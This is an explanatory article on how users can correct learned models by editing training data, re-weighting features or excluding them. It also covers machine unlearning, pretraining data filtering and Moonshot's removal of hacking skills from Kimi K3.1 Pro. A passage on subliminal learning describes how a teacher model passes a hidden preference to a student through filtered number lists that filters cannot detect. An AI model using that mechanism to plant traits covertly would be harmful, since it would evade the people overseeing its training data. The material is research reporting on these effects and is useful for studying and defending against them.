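# User control over learned models: editing training data, re-weighting features and excluding features

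## What a user can change in a trained model

Interactive machine learning builds and corrects a model in a short loop. The system shows its output, a person corrects it, and the model updates at once. The person is often an end user, someone who uses the model but usually has no training in machine learning, such as a person whose email it sorts into folders. End users can correct a model in three broad ways: by changing the examples it learned from, how much a property of the input counts, or which properties the model uses. The third way includes exclusion, an instruction that a property must not affect the output, which is easy to give but often hard to enforce.

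### How a supervised model learns

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with known answers. Google's *Supervised Learning* compares an example to a row in a spreadsheet. Most columns hold features, the input properties the model uses, and one column holds the label, the correct answer. In a model that predicts rainfall, the features might be temperature, humidity and air pressure, and the label is the amount of rain that fell. In an email sorter, the features are typically the message's words and sender, and the label is the folder where the message belongs.

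During training, the model makes a prediction for an example, and the training program compares it with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers based on the difference. In Google's example, the model predicts 1.15 inches of rain when the true figure is 0.75, and the adjustment moves the next prediction closer to 0.75. After many such steps, developers test the model on examples without giving it the labels. They often measure classifiers with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of items put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of items belonging in the category that the model found). Retraining means running the training again after something has changed, usually the data.

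In simple models the internal numbers have a plain meaning. In 2007 Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, sorted email with naive Bayes, an old and still common text classifier, which gives each folder k a score:

score(k) = Σⱼ wⱼₖ · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is 1 if feature j (a word, say) is present in the message and 0 if absent. The weight wⱼₖ measures how strongly the feature counts towards folder k, and it can be negative. The model puts the message in the folder with the highest score.

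A model like this is readable because a person can look up the weight of "hockey" and change it. A neural network is opaque because it spreads what it has learned over a very large number of parameters, none of which is the weight of "hockey". It mostly learns its own representation, the set of variables it uses to describe its input. This representation may encode a concept, a human-understandable property such as gender, even if no single parameter stands for it. People who want to know what an opaque model relies on have to use attributions, which are estimates of how much each input feature contributed to one output.

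### The short loop

Developers have always been able to edit a model's training data and re-weight or exclude its features. Everyone else has to take a complaint to them and wait for a new model. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine learning specialists and biochemists built a taxonomy of proteins. The specialists grouped the protein structures and showed the result to the biochemists at a meeting. The biochemists objected that two proteins belonged apart, or that some group was too small, and the specialists adjusted the parameters and recomputed everything for the next meeting. The process frustrated the specialists enough that they wrote new algorithms, which let people try many groupings in one sitting.

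Interactive machine learning lets users update a model directly instead of through meetings. Amershi and colleagues describe its updates as rapid (they follow the user's input immediately), focused (they affect one aspect of the model) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, call it a loop of "set-and-check". Small steps matter because a person without technical knowledge can learn what an edit does only by making it and looking at the result.

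An often-cited early example is Crayons, a program for teaching a computer to pick out objects in camera images, which Fails and Olsen presented in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003). Amershi and colleagues credit the pair with bringing the phrase "interactive machine learning" into research on human-computer interaction. A designer who wants software to track a hand, for example, paints a few strokes on a photograph, some with a "skin" crayon and some with a "background" crayon. Crayons trains a classifier on those pixels and shows how it classifies every pixel in the photograph. If the edge of the hand is classified as background, the designer paints a correction there and has Crayons train a new classifier.

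Fails and Olsen wanted each round of training to take one to three seconds, and they accepted somewhat lower quality to achieve this. Crayons uses a decision tree, a chain of threshold tests on features, and it looks for thresholds only in the middle fifth of each feature's values. The resulting classifier learns less from the same data, but a designer can correct it so quickly that she still finishes sooner. Five briefly trained people used the tool on four tasks until 98% of pixels matched a careful hand classification. Finding a laser spot took 39 seconds on average, finding skin took 5 minutes 20 seconds, and nobody needed more than seven minutes for any task. Fails and Olsen say from experience that programming such classifiers by hand takes days, weeks or months, but they did not time anyone doing it. People who painted a little before checking the result finished faster than those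 who painted a lot first.

Users of Crayons can change the classifier only by painting pixels to add training data. The program computes about 175 features for each pixel from colour values at the pixel and in the regions around it, but does not show the user any of them. A designer who suspects that the classifier is relying on the colour of the carpet cannot directly exclude that colour, and painting more pixels may not fix the problem.

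### Alice, Bob and the hockey mail

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of why waiting for a model to learn from more data may not be enough. Alice is an engineer with email folders for her project, an office sports pool and individual colleagues. She wants a message from her colleague Bob to go to "sports" if it is about hockey, to "project" if it is about their current project, and to "Bob" if it is about neither. Alice does not have enough mail from Bob to train a model on these distinctions, and the hockey season may be over by the time she does.

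Suppose Alice drags a message from Bob about hockey into "sports". The label records where the message belongs, but not that hockey is the reason. Naive Bayes learns by counting, so retraining raises the counts of both "hockey" and "from Bob" in the sports folder. Suppose that after several such corrections both features have a weight of 2 towards "sports", the word "deadline" has a weight of 1 towards "project", and all other weights are zero. If Bob then writes about a deadline, his message scores 2 for "sports" and 1 for "project". The model files it under "sports" because it has learned to sort by sender, even though all of Alice's corrections were right.

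More examples would eventually separate the two features if Bob wrote about enough different things. So far, Alice has used training data edits, which involve adding, relabelling or deleting examples and then updating the model. Feature re-weighting would let her directly raise the influence of "hockey" or lower that of the sender. She could also edit the representation by adding a word such as "playoffs" that the model has not been using, or by excluding the sender. Kulesza and colleagues built a prototype, EluciDebug, that lets users label examples, re-weight features and change the word list in the same interface.

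Dudley and Kristensson distinguish direct manipulation, in which the user adjusts the model's parameters, from indirect manipulation, in which she relabels or adds data. Direct edits can save considerable effort. Dudley and Kristensson cite a finding by Raghavan and colleagues that people take up to five times as long to assign a document to a topic as to mark a word as important for that topic. But changing feature weights requires either a simple, interpretable model or a strong understanding of a complicated one, as Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. For opaque models, researchers have tried letting users correct explanations instead. The system shows which words or image regions drove a prediction, the user corrects that explanation, and retraining pushes the model towards behaviour that fits the correction.

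### What people ask for

Designers chose most of these controls. To find out what people would ask for if no interface limited them, Stumpf and colleagues gave 13 students without a computer science background a table, pens and paper printouts of email. The 122 messages came from the public archive of the energy company Enron, and their original owner had filed them under Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Each participant looked through 40 filed messages to become familiar with the folders, then worked through three 15-minute blocks. Every printout showed a predicted folder and an explanation, which took a different form in each block: the rule behind the prediction, the words with the strongest weights, or the most similar training message. The researchers asked participants to think aloud, correct the folder where necessary and help make the predictions as good as possible.

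The participants had plenty to say. Stumpf and colleagues sorted 331 suggestions by the kind of change they would require.

| Kind of change | Suggestions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words as features | 175 | 53% | Use "changes" and "policy" as signs of Enron News |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 52 | 16% | Allow rules containing NOT |
| Different weight or importance | 39 | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
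| Different way of extracting features | 34 | 10% | Recognise a web address as such |
| Combinations of features | 17 | 5% | Treat a first and last name together as one sign |
| Relations between messages or people | 14 | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |

In the study, 53% of the suggestions concerned which features the model should use, and only about one in eight concerned how much a feature should count. This strongly suggests that labels alone are a poor way for users to convey what they know. The 53% includes requests both to add words and to drop them, so we can't tell from the study how often people want to exclude a word.

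Stumpf and colleagues estimated in 2007 that existing algorithms could incorporate roughly half of the suggestions. The easy ones, 27% of the total, changed weights, words or word combinations and required only knowledge of English that a program could get from large text collections or online resources. Another 24% asked for the same kinds of change but required common sense, such as knowing that "qualifications" is a good word for finding résumés. Standard classifiers could not use the suggestion that a message belongs under company news because its author chairs the company. They processed one message at a time and had no information about people's jobs. A current language model would easily handle most of that background knowledge, but that doesn't guarantee it would act reliably on the user's suggestions.

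The suggestions were also less spontaneous than they appear in the table, because participants tended to edit what the explanations showed them. Explanations that listed keywords produced 69% of the requests to change a weight, and explanations that showed a similar message produced 63% of the requests for combinations. No one retrained a model on the suggestions, so the study measures what users wanted to change but not whether the changes would have helped. Some would probably have made the model worse, since participants disagreed with the predicted folder 28% of the time and were wrong in about a fifth of those cases, judged by the original owner's filing.

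One participant complained that "points" was the only keyword behind a prediction, but the classifier had used every word in the message. The explanation had displayed only the strongest words that the two similar messages shared. If the participant had edited the model to change how it used that keyword, they would have been trying to fix a problem in the explanation.

### Which actions retrain the model

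A newer classification looks at the system's half of the exchange. Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PRAXA*, went through 141 publications on what-if analysis, the practice of changing something in a data set or model to see what happens to the prediction. They found six recurring pairs of user action and system response:

- The user selects part of the data (some rows, some features), and the system cuts the data down to match.
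- The user derives a new feature from old ones, and the system adds it to the data set.
- The user perturbs an input value or a model parameter, and the system reruns the existing model.
- The user sets constraints and a goal, and the system searches for inputs that satisfy them.
- The user re-weights features, and the system retrains the model.
- The user compares outcomes, and the system lines up the scenarios.

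Only re-weighting normally leads to retraining, though switching to another type of model can also trigger it. Lowering a price by 10% to see the effect on predicted sales doesn't change the sales model, and this kind of input change accounts for about half of the workflows in the collection. The line between changing a model and changing its input is a little blurry, because Gathani and colleagues count feature weights among a model's parameters, and perturbing a parameter leads only to a rerun. The six actions don't include adding labels, which is the only thing a Crayons user can do.

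Excluding a feature has no entry of its own either. It appears once under selection, where business analysts drop economic indicators they cannot influence, and once under constraints, where a fairness requirement keeps gender out of a model. Neither action is paired with retraining as a response. This matters because a program can blank out the sender of each message and rerun the old model, or it can train a new model on data without the sender. Both programs could correctly report that they no longer use the sender, but they may file the same message in different places.

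### Carried out is not the same as effective

An edit may not have the effect the user intended, even after the system accepts it. Dudley and Kristensson compare steering a model to pushing an object with high and variable inertia, where a single push may produce little or no movement. They also describe a gap between input and intent, in which users choose examples for features that they perceive but the model may be unable to represent.

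In research on topic models, which group the words of a document collection into themes, the dissertation *Designing for the Human in the Loop* distinguishes adherence, whether the model incorporates feedback as the user expected, from stability, whether anything else changes unexpectedly. Its participants disliked slow updates most, followed by poor adherence, but were divided on instability, which some liked. *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure of control that compares the result of an edit with what the user expected. In its simulations, methods that treated the edit as a prior assumption gave better control than methods that imposed it as a constraint, but the constraints produced better topics.

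Asking users whether an edit worked can't replace measuring its effect. In two experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants judged a text classifier, and some did so by correcting its lists of relevant words. The classifier's accuracy did not change, but participants in every condition thought it improved over time.

After telling her program to ignore the sender, Alice has two things to check. The first is whether the exclusion took effect. In a readable model, she can see whether the weight on Bob's address is zero or the feature is gone. The second is whether the program now sorts Bob's mail by subject. If Bob signs every message the same way, his signature can serve as a proxy, a permitted feature that stands in for the excluded one. Alice could then change the address on one of his messages, see it go to the same folder as before, and wrongly conclude that the program no longer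 sorts by sender.

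## Adding, correcting and deleting training examples

Moving a message to the right folder is the easiest correction Alice can make, because she doesn't have to know how the program works. In many programs it is also the only one available. But undoing something the model has wrongly learned can take many corrections.

### What a label changes

Suppose Alice's sports folder holds five messages, four of them from Bob, and her project folder holds five, none from Bob. To estimate how typical Bob is of each folder, naive Bayes counts his messages and everyone else's. It usually adds one to both counts, so that a sender who has not yet appeared in a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. Bob's share is then (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7, in sports and (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 1/7, in project. His name on a new message favours sports by five to one. (The weights in the scoring formula are logarithms of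 probabilities like these, which is why the model can add them up.)

Bob starts writing about the project, and Alice files k of his new messages in the project folder. His share of that folder becomes (k + 1)/(k + 7), while his share of sports stays at 5/7. The two shares are equal when k is 14, so Alice has to make 14 corrections before the sender feature stops favouring sports, whereas removing that feature would have taken one step. This calculation ignores folder size, which naive Bayes also counts as evidence.

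Alice could also edit the messages she already has:

| Edit | Bob's share of sports | Bob's share of project | What the sender favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5/7 | 1/7 | Sports, 5 to 1 |
| File 1 new message from Bob under project | 5/7 | 2/8 | Sports, 2.9 to 1 |
| File 5 new messages | 5/7 | 6/12 | Sports, 1.4 to 1 |
| File 14 new messages | 5/7 | 15/21 | Neither |
| Delete 1 of Bob's sports messages | 4/6 | 1/7 | Sports, 4.7 to 1 |
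| Delete all 4 | 1/3 | 1/7 | Sports, 2.3 to 1 |
| Move all 4 to project | 1/3 | 5/11 | Project, 1.4 to 1 |

The first correction has the largest effect, and each later one has less. Deletion works surprisingly badly. If Alice deletes all four of Bob's messages, the sports folder holds only one message, and the added counts alone give Bob a share of 1/3. She also loses four good examples of hockey mail. Moving the four messages reverses the preference, but only because she has given them the wrong label.

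Old models are harder to shift. If both folders held ten times as many messages in the same proportions, Alice would need 190 corrections.

Alice's corrections also have side effects. If Bob mentions Thursday's meeting in most of the 14 messages, the model learns to treat "Thursday" as evidence for the project folder. The labels can't prevent this, because Alice would have given the same ones whether the sender, a misleading word or a missing word caused the errors.

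*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) discusses image classifiers that rely on a watermark because it happens to accompany one class in the training data. Every label is correct and accuracy during training is high, but the model does poorly on images without the watermark. More labelled images from the same source would repeat the coincidence. The user needs examples in which the watermark does not predict the class, such as watermarked images of another class, and some systems generate artificial ones from a user's advice about features. Editing the features themselves can be quicker. Kulesza and colleagues found that people using EluciDebug corrected mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional system.

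### Letting the system choose the questions

In active learning, the system selects unlabelled examples for a person to label, since some examples may improve the model more than others. A common rule is to choose the example with the least certain prediction, because a label that confirms a confident prediction changes the model little. Amershi and colleagues note that active learning has reduced the number of labels needed in text classification and object recognition, where labellers are often paid to work for long periods.

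Active learning could help Alice if it selected a message whose sender suggests one folder and whose words suggest another. But it misses mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. If the sender outweighs everything else in Bob's message about a deadline, the model confidently assigns the message to sports, and active learning is unlikely to select it for Alice to label. Asking her for a message's folder also doesn't show her which feature made the prediction uncertain. Teso and colleagues describe the learner in this arrangement as essentially a black box, because the user can't see what it has learned or how an answer changes it.

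Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment by Cakmak and others in which participants taught a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples, but participants found its stream of questions annoying and had a poorer understanding of how it was learning. Some said they would "turn their brain off".

What users see between labels can affect both the quality of the model they train and the effort it takes. *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) describes experiments with CueFlik, an image search tool. A user who wants "pictures with quiet scenery" marks some search results as matching and others as not matching. CueFlik then adjusts how much hue, brightness, edges, texture and other properties count when it compares two images, and re-ranks the results. Users trained significantly better models, with fewer examples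 and in less time, when CueFlik showed only the best and worst matches than when it showed all the images in ranked order. Adding examples chosen by active learning made no significant difference to either version.

The researchers suggest that the full ranking drew people's attention to doubtful images in the middle. As people labelled more of these, CueFlik may have begun to learn irrelevant aspects of them. In a later experiment, participants often kept labelling after the model had stopped improving, and with every interface the final model was worse than the best earlier one.

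When CueFlik let people undo steps, remove examples or return to an earlier model, they did so in 68% of tasks and built better models in the same amount of time. One participant compared working without these options to "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". People who saw a graph of each model's estimated reliability spent longer trying to raise it, but their models were no better.

### Tracing an output back to its examples

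To undo a bad label, a user first has to find it. In a large data set, influence functions can help by estimating how an output would change if a given example had not been in the training data. The direct way to find out is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare, but that is impractical for thousands of examples. Influence functions approximate the result from the model as it stands:

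change in error on the output ≈ (1/n) · g(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient g(example) gives, for each model parameter, how fast the error on that example would change if the parameter changed. The gradient g(output) is the same for the output under investigation. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current parameters. Where the curvature is high, the other examples constrain the parameters so strongly that deleting one example hardly changes them, and multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this. A positive result means that deleting the example would increase the error on the output, so the example was helping. An example with a large negative result may have caused the mistake.

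The approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error and that deleting one example changes the parameters only slightly. Large neural networks fit these assumptions poorly. Their H also has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it far too big to compute, so software has to approximate it as well.

Teso and colleagues describe interfaces that use this kind of explanation to show the training examples behind a prediction, so that the user can correct any wrong labels among them. This suits a model that has learned from a few mislabelled examples, but it helps Alice less because Bob's four hockey messages are all labelled correctly. Deleting any one of them only reduces how strongly the sender counts towards sports from 5 to 1 to 4.7 to 1. An influence score can help her find the messages, but she has to notice for herself that they share a sender.

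### Deleting an example from a trained model

Deleting a message from a naive Bayes model is simple and exact. The program subtracts the message from its counts, which leaves the same model it would have had without that message. A neural network has nothing comparable to subtract, because each training example changed many parameters and each change depended on the earlier ones.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples anyway, for instance because someone has a legal right to have their data erased. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the goal as

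U(M, D_f) ≈ A(D_r)

An unlearning procedure, U, edits a trained model, M, to remove the effect of a set of training examples called the forget set, D_f. Unlearning succeeds if the edited model behaves like one trained with the original algorithm, A, on only the remaining examples, called the retain set, D_r.

Retraining from scratch on the retain set meets this standard by definition, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every deletion request to a large language model. Retraining in shards takes less. The developer splits the data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. The removal is as complete as with full retraining, but each model is trained on a twentieth of the data, which can reduce accuracy. The savings also shrink when many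 requests arrive at once, because 20 randomly placed deletions would affect about 13 of the 20 shards on average. Sharding is also hard to reconcile with the way language models are built, since they gain much of their ability from training one very large network on all the data.

Most work on language models therefore uses approximate unlearning, which edits the finished model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to increase the error on the forget set, usually while a second term in the objective protects performance on the retain set. Another method trains the model on the forget set with random labels. Both can make a model perform worse on the deleted material, but the model may still hold information that it no longer produces.

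### Whether unlearned material returns

Researchers often test unlearning by relearning, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much comes back. Xu and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, a language model with six billion parameters. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set, and unlearning cut this by up to 21 points. After one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, the scores for two of the methods they highlight rose back to about 77%.

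Fine-tuning on the deleted text is a harsh test of deletion, because even a model that had never seen the text would learn something from it. A comparison with a model retrained without the text is more informative, and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes one. Models treated with three common methods, including gradient ascent, rapidly recovered the deleted knowledge. The paper's own method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining.

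If a model recovers deleted facts after training on text that doesn't contain them, it is harder to argue that it simply learned them again. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, tested three methods and found that such training raised scores on the forget set for every method and data set, even when the new text had little to do with the deleted subject. More closely related text brought back more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that recovery depends on the text's form rather than its topic. In its experiments, text about the same people or things in a different format did not restore the deleted information, but text in the same format about different people or things did. For example, a question and answer about one author could help bring back the answers about another.

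This pattern makes sense if unlearning blocks access to a fact without removing it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that unlearning by fine-tuning disables a shared retrieval pathway. It also reports that unlearned models needed substantially fewer fine-tuning steps to recover forgotten knowledge when that knowledge had remained more accessible inside them (rank correlation −0.70).

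Forgotten knowledge can sometimes return without new training. Developers often compress a model before release by rounding its parameters to a few possible values, typically the 16 that four bits can represent. If unlearning moved a parameter from 0.31 to 0.33 and both values round to 0.3, compression cancels the edit. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that four-bit compression can restore up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and none combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression.

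Some results are better. The method in *KUDA* (2026) changes the model's internal representation of the deleted knowledge, and the forgetting largely survived eight-bit and four-bit compression. Xu and colleagues found that when unlearning had damaged the model so heavily that its general performance collapsed, compression could not restore the material, although relearning still could. They also report one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible. It seems that small edits are easy to reverse and large ones tend to damage other abilities, and few methods so far have avoided both problems.

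Removing material before training works much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that matched a list of keywords, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version sent some of the matches to a classifier, which could keep harmless ones. The resulting models had little of the unwanted knowledge and performed as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. They could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt.

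### When filtered data still passes on a trait

Deleting examples can also fail to remove what a model learned from them, because the remaining examples may contain the same information. If Alice deletes every message containing "hockey", her model can still learn about hockey from messages containing "playoffs" and "goalie". A careful person could find those messages too, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that shows no trace of it to a reader.

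van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the central experiment. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded anything that was not a properly formatted list. (In the original experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the filter removed 23–38% of the data.) They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. When asked about their favourite animal, students often named the teacher's more frequently than the controls did.

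When the researchers used politicians instead of animals, the Qwen2.5-7B student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Lists of chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers, and a third model, Ministral8B, showed almost no effect.

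The signal appears to lie partly in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in a set of lists with a random draw that matched only the teacher's overall frequencies. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models but 5–36% in OLMo models, so frequency does not fully explain the effect. A filter for mentions of animals would not flag such a list. Even a classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

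How much the student inherits depends heavily on its similarity to the teacher. Tang and colleagues ran many students in each arrangement and counted those that favoured the animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
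| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting parameters, and their theory relied on the models sharing the same ones. Tang and colleagues show that transfer can occur even when the starting parameters differ, though it is usually much weaker.

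Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, 50% of a student model's answers named wolves when the system prompt matched the one from fine-tuning, compared with 13% when the prompt was empty and 9% before fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer while fine-tuning all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated rounds of training.

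In these experiments, a model that has the trait writes the training data, and the student is usually closely related to that model. Under those conditions, someone can delete every example that mentions a preference and still pass the preference on. This doesn't mean that every deleted example leaves a hidden trace.

### Removing a skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking skills from its new commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by editing the training data. It planned to publish the model's parameters for anyone to download and did not want to make hacking easier. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and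 to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed the security-related material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot also trained a version with the security material left in, so the effect of removing it can be measured. In Moonshot's test, the model receives a program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint, and has three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run code of its own choosing. The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the removal doubled the failure rate. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The released version therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

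One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw uses the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. Facts about dangerous viruses are easier to separate from other training data because they appear in documents that a keyword search can find. The timing of the edit may also matter. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3. Removing material from later stages of training would not erase what K3 had already learned.

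A developer made this edit. Someone who uses Kimi through an app could not have made it, because they have no access to the training data. They also have no second version of the model for comparison, to see what a deletion changed.

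## Adding, removing and re-weighting features in readable models

Cancelling the sender's influence by labelling messages took Alice 14 corrections. In a readable model, she can edit the features directly instead of waiting for 14 suitable messages.

### Marking words instead of messages

The simplest edit of this kind is feature labelling, in which a user marks a word as a sign of a class, such as "hockey" for sports. The program decides how much extra influence the word gets, so the user doesn't supply a number.

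Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2005), in *InterActive Feature Selection*, tested how well people can identify informative features. For each of five sorting tasks, such as telling baseball posts from hockey posts, they used the whole labelled collection to find the 20 most informative words and short phrases. They mixed these with less informative ones and showed them one at a time to eight people, who marked each as relevant or not. The participants took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word, compared with 14.3 seconds for a document. They found 65% of the top 20, and 58% of the words they marked belonged there. The corresponding figures for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents were 38% and 35%.

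The sample was small, with only eight people, five of them computer science students. They also found words slightly harder to judge than documents, even though they judged words faster. In a longer article, *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (2006), Raghavan and colleagues give "ct" as an example of a word that people can miss. It is a strong sign of a news report about company earnings, but a reader who doesn't know that it stands for "cents" may reject it.

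The 2005 experiments used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that gives each word a weight and looks for the widest gap between two classes. Before training, the program multiplied the values of the marked words by 10. Training favours small weights, and a feature with large values can separate the classes with a small weight, so the classifier relies more on it. In an example with two equally useful words, multiplying one word's values by 10 gave it ten times the weight of the other. Because its values were also ten times as large, its effect on the score was a hundred times that of the other word. The program kept the other words because the researchers expected people to overlook some useful ones.

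Raghavan and colleagues then simulated users who labelled documents and marked words in the same session, using the eight participants' word choices. With seven labelled documents, marking words raised the F1 score from 0.04 to 0.60 for finding articles about Hurricane Mitch, and from 0.49 to 0.60 on the baseball and hockey task. With 22 labelled documents, the score on the baseball and hockey task rose less, from 0.63 to 0.70.

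Advice about which words matter helps a classifier most when labels are scarce. With few examples, the classifier can't tell useful words from those that match a label by chance, but it learns the difference as examples accumulate. On the same baseball and hockey task, 22 documents and an ideal choice of words gave an F1 score of 0.83, while 1,000 documents and the full vocabulary gave 0.96.

### The words that users choose

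In *End-User Feature Labeling* (2013), Das, Moore and colleagues ran a larger study with 43 people who had no background in machine learning. Each participant saw 24 newsgroup posts about computers, things for sale, medicine and space. They had twelve minutes to highlight any text they thought would help a program sort future posts.

Participants highlighted an average of 32 features each, or about eight per topic. About 40% of these were not in the program's feature set, which contained only single words and left out very common ones. Participants added phrases such as "space shuttle", combinations such as "cold" with "flu", and "for sale" together with a dollar sign. Including every possible phrase and combination in advance would give a program far too many features to learn from.

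On average, the participants' choices were less than half as informative as those a computer made using all the labels. For medicine, the computer's top choice was "writes", which no participant picked. The word probably comes from the line introducing a quoted message in newsgroup replies ("Smith writes"). If so, it has more to do with how people used these newsgroups than with medicine, and a participant who ignored it may have chosen better than their score.

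Das and colleagues designed a method to cope with such noisy advice. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Ordinarily it learns one set of weights from all the training examples. The locally weighted version learns a new set for every message it has to classify, and gives nearby training examples more influence:

influence of an example = exp(−d² / k²)

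Here d is the distance between the training example and the new message, which is usually small if they share many words. The constant k controls how quickly an example's influence falls with distance. In Das and colleagues' method, words marked by the user also affect the distance. If the new message contains words that the user marked for medicine, the medical examples move closer and the others move away. A badly chosen word therefore changes which examples count most, but the labelled examples still determine the weights.

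When the researchers included the features that participants had created, every method that learned from labelled posts did better with the participants' advice than without it. The best of these methods was a version of naive Bayes that gives each marked word a higher starting count for its class. It comes from *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011), which describes a tool that learns from labels on both words and documents. The locally weighted method also handled the noise well.

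With real users' advice, some scores were about 10% lower than with the computer's ideal choices. One support vector method that also learned from unlabelled posts had done well with ideal advice, but with real advice it did worse than a plain support vector machine given no advice. A method that has worked only with ideal advice may therefore fail with real users.

### How EluciDebug re-weights a word

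Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug to look like an email program, with a bar chart of all the words the classifier uses and one bar per folder for each word. Users can drag a bar up or down to change how much a word counts toward a folder. They can also add or delete words, and they see at once which predictions change.

The classifier is a version of naive Bayes that counts every occurrence of a word. For each folder it estimates how likely a word is to appear there:

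Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages, and ΣF is the total for all words in the vocabulary. The virtual count p adds imaginary appearances, normally 1 for every word, as in the calculation of Bob's shares. To score a folder, the program starts with the folder's share of all training messages and multiplies it by the probability of each word in the new message.

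Dragging a bar up increases p for that word in that folder. Suppose Alice's vocabulary has 100 words and her sports messages contain 200 occurrences of them, including 3 of "hockey". The probability of "hockey" is then (1 + 3)/(100 + 200), or 1.3%. If she raises p from 1 to 10, the probability becomes (10 + 3)/(109 + 200), or 4.2%. Each "hockey" in a new message now counts about 3.2 times as strongly towards sports. This has the same effect as adding nine occurrences of "hockey" to her sports messages without the other words that real messages would contain, such as the sender's name or "Thursday".

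Deleting a word removes its probability from every folder's score. Naive Bayes estimates each word separately, so the probabilities of the remaining words hardly change.

### Why the edit fades

The nine extra mentions matter less as Alice labels more mail. The table shows what happens if the sports folder grows while "hockey" stays just as common in it.

| Word occurrences in the folder | Of these, "hockey" | Probability with p = 1 | Probability with p = 10 | Effect of the edit |
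|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 1.33% | 4.21% | × 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 1.48% | 1.90% | × 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 300 | 1.50% | 1.54% | × 1.03 |

Alice hasn't changed her mind, and the new messages don't contradict her. Her edit fades only because she keeps using the program.

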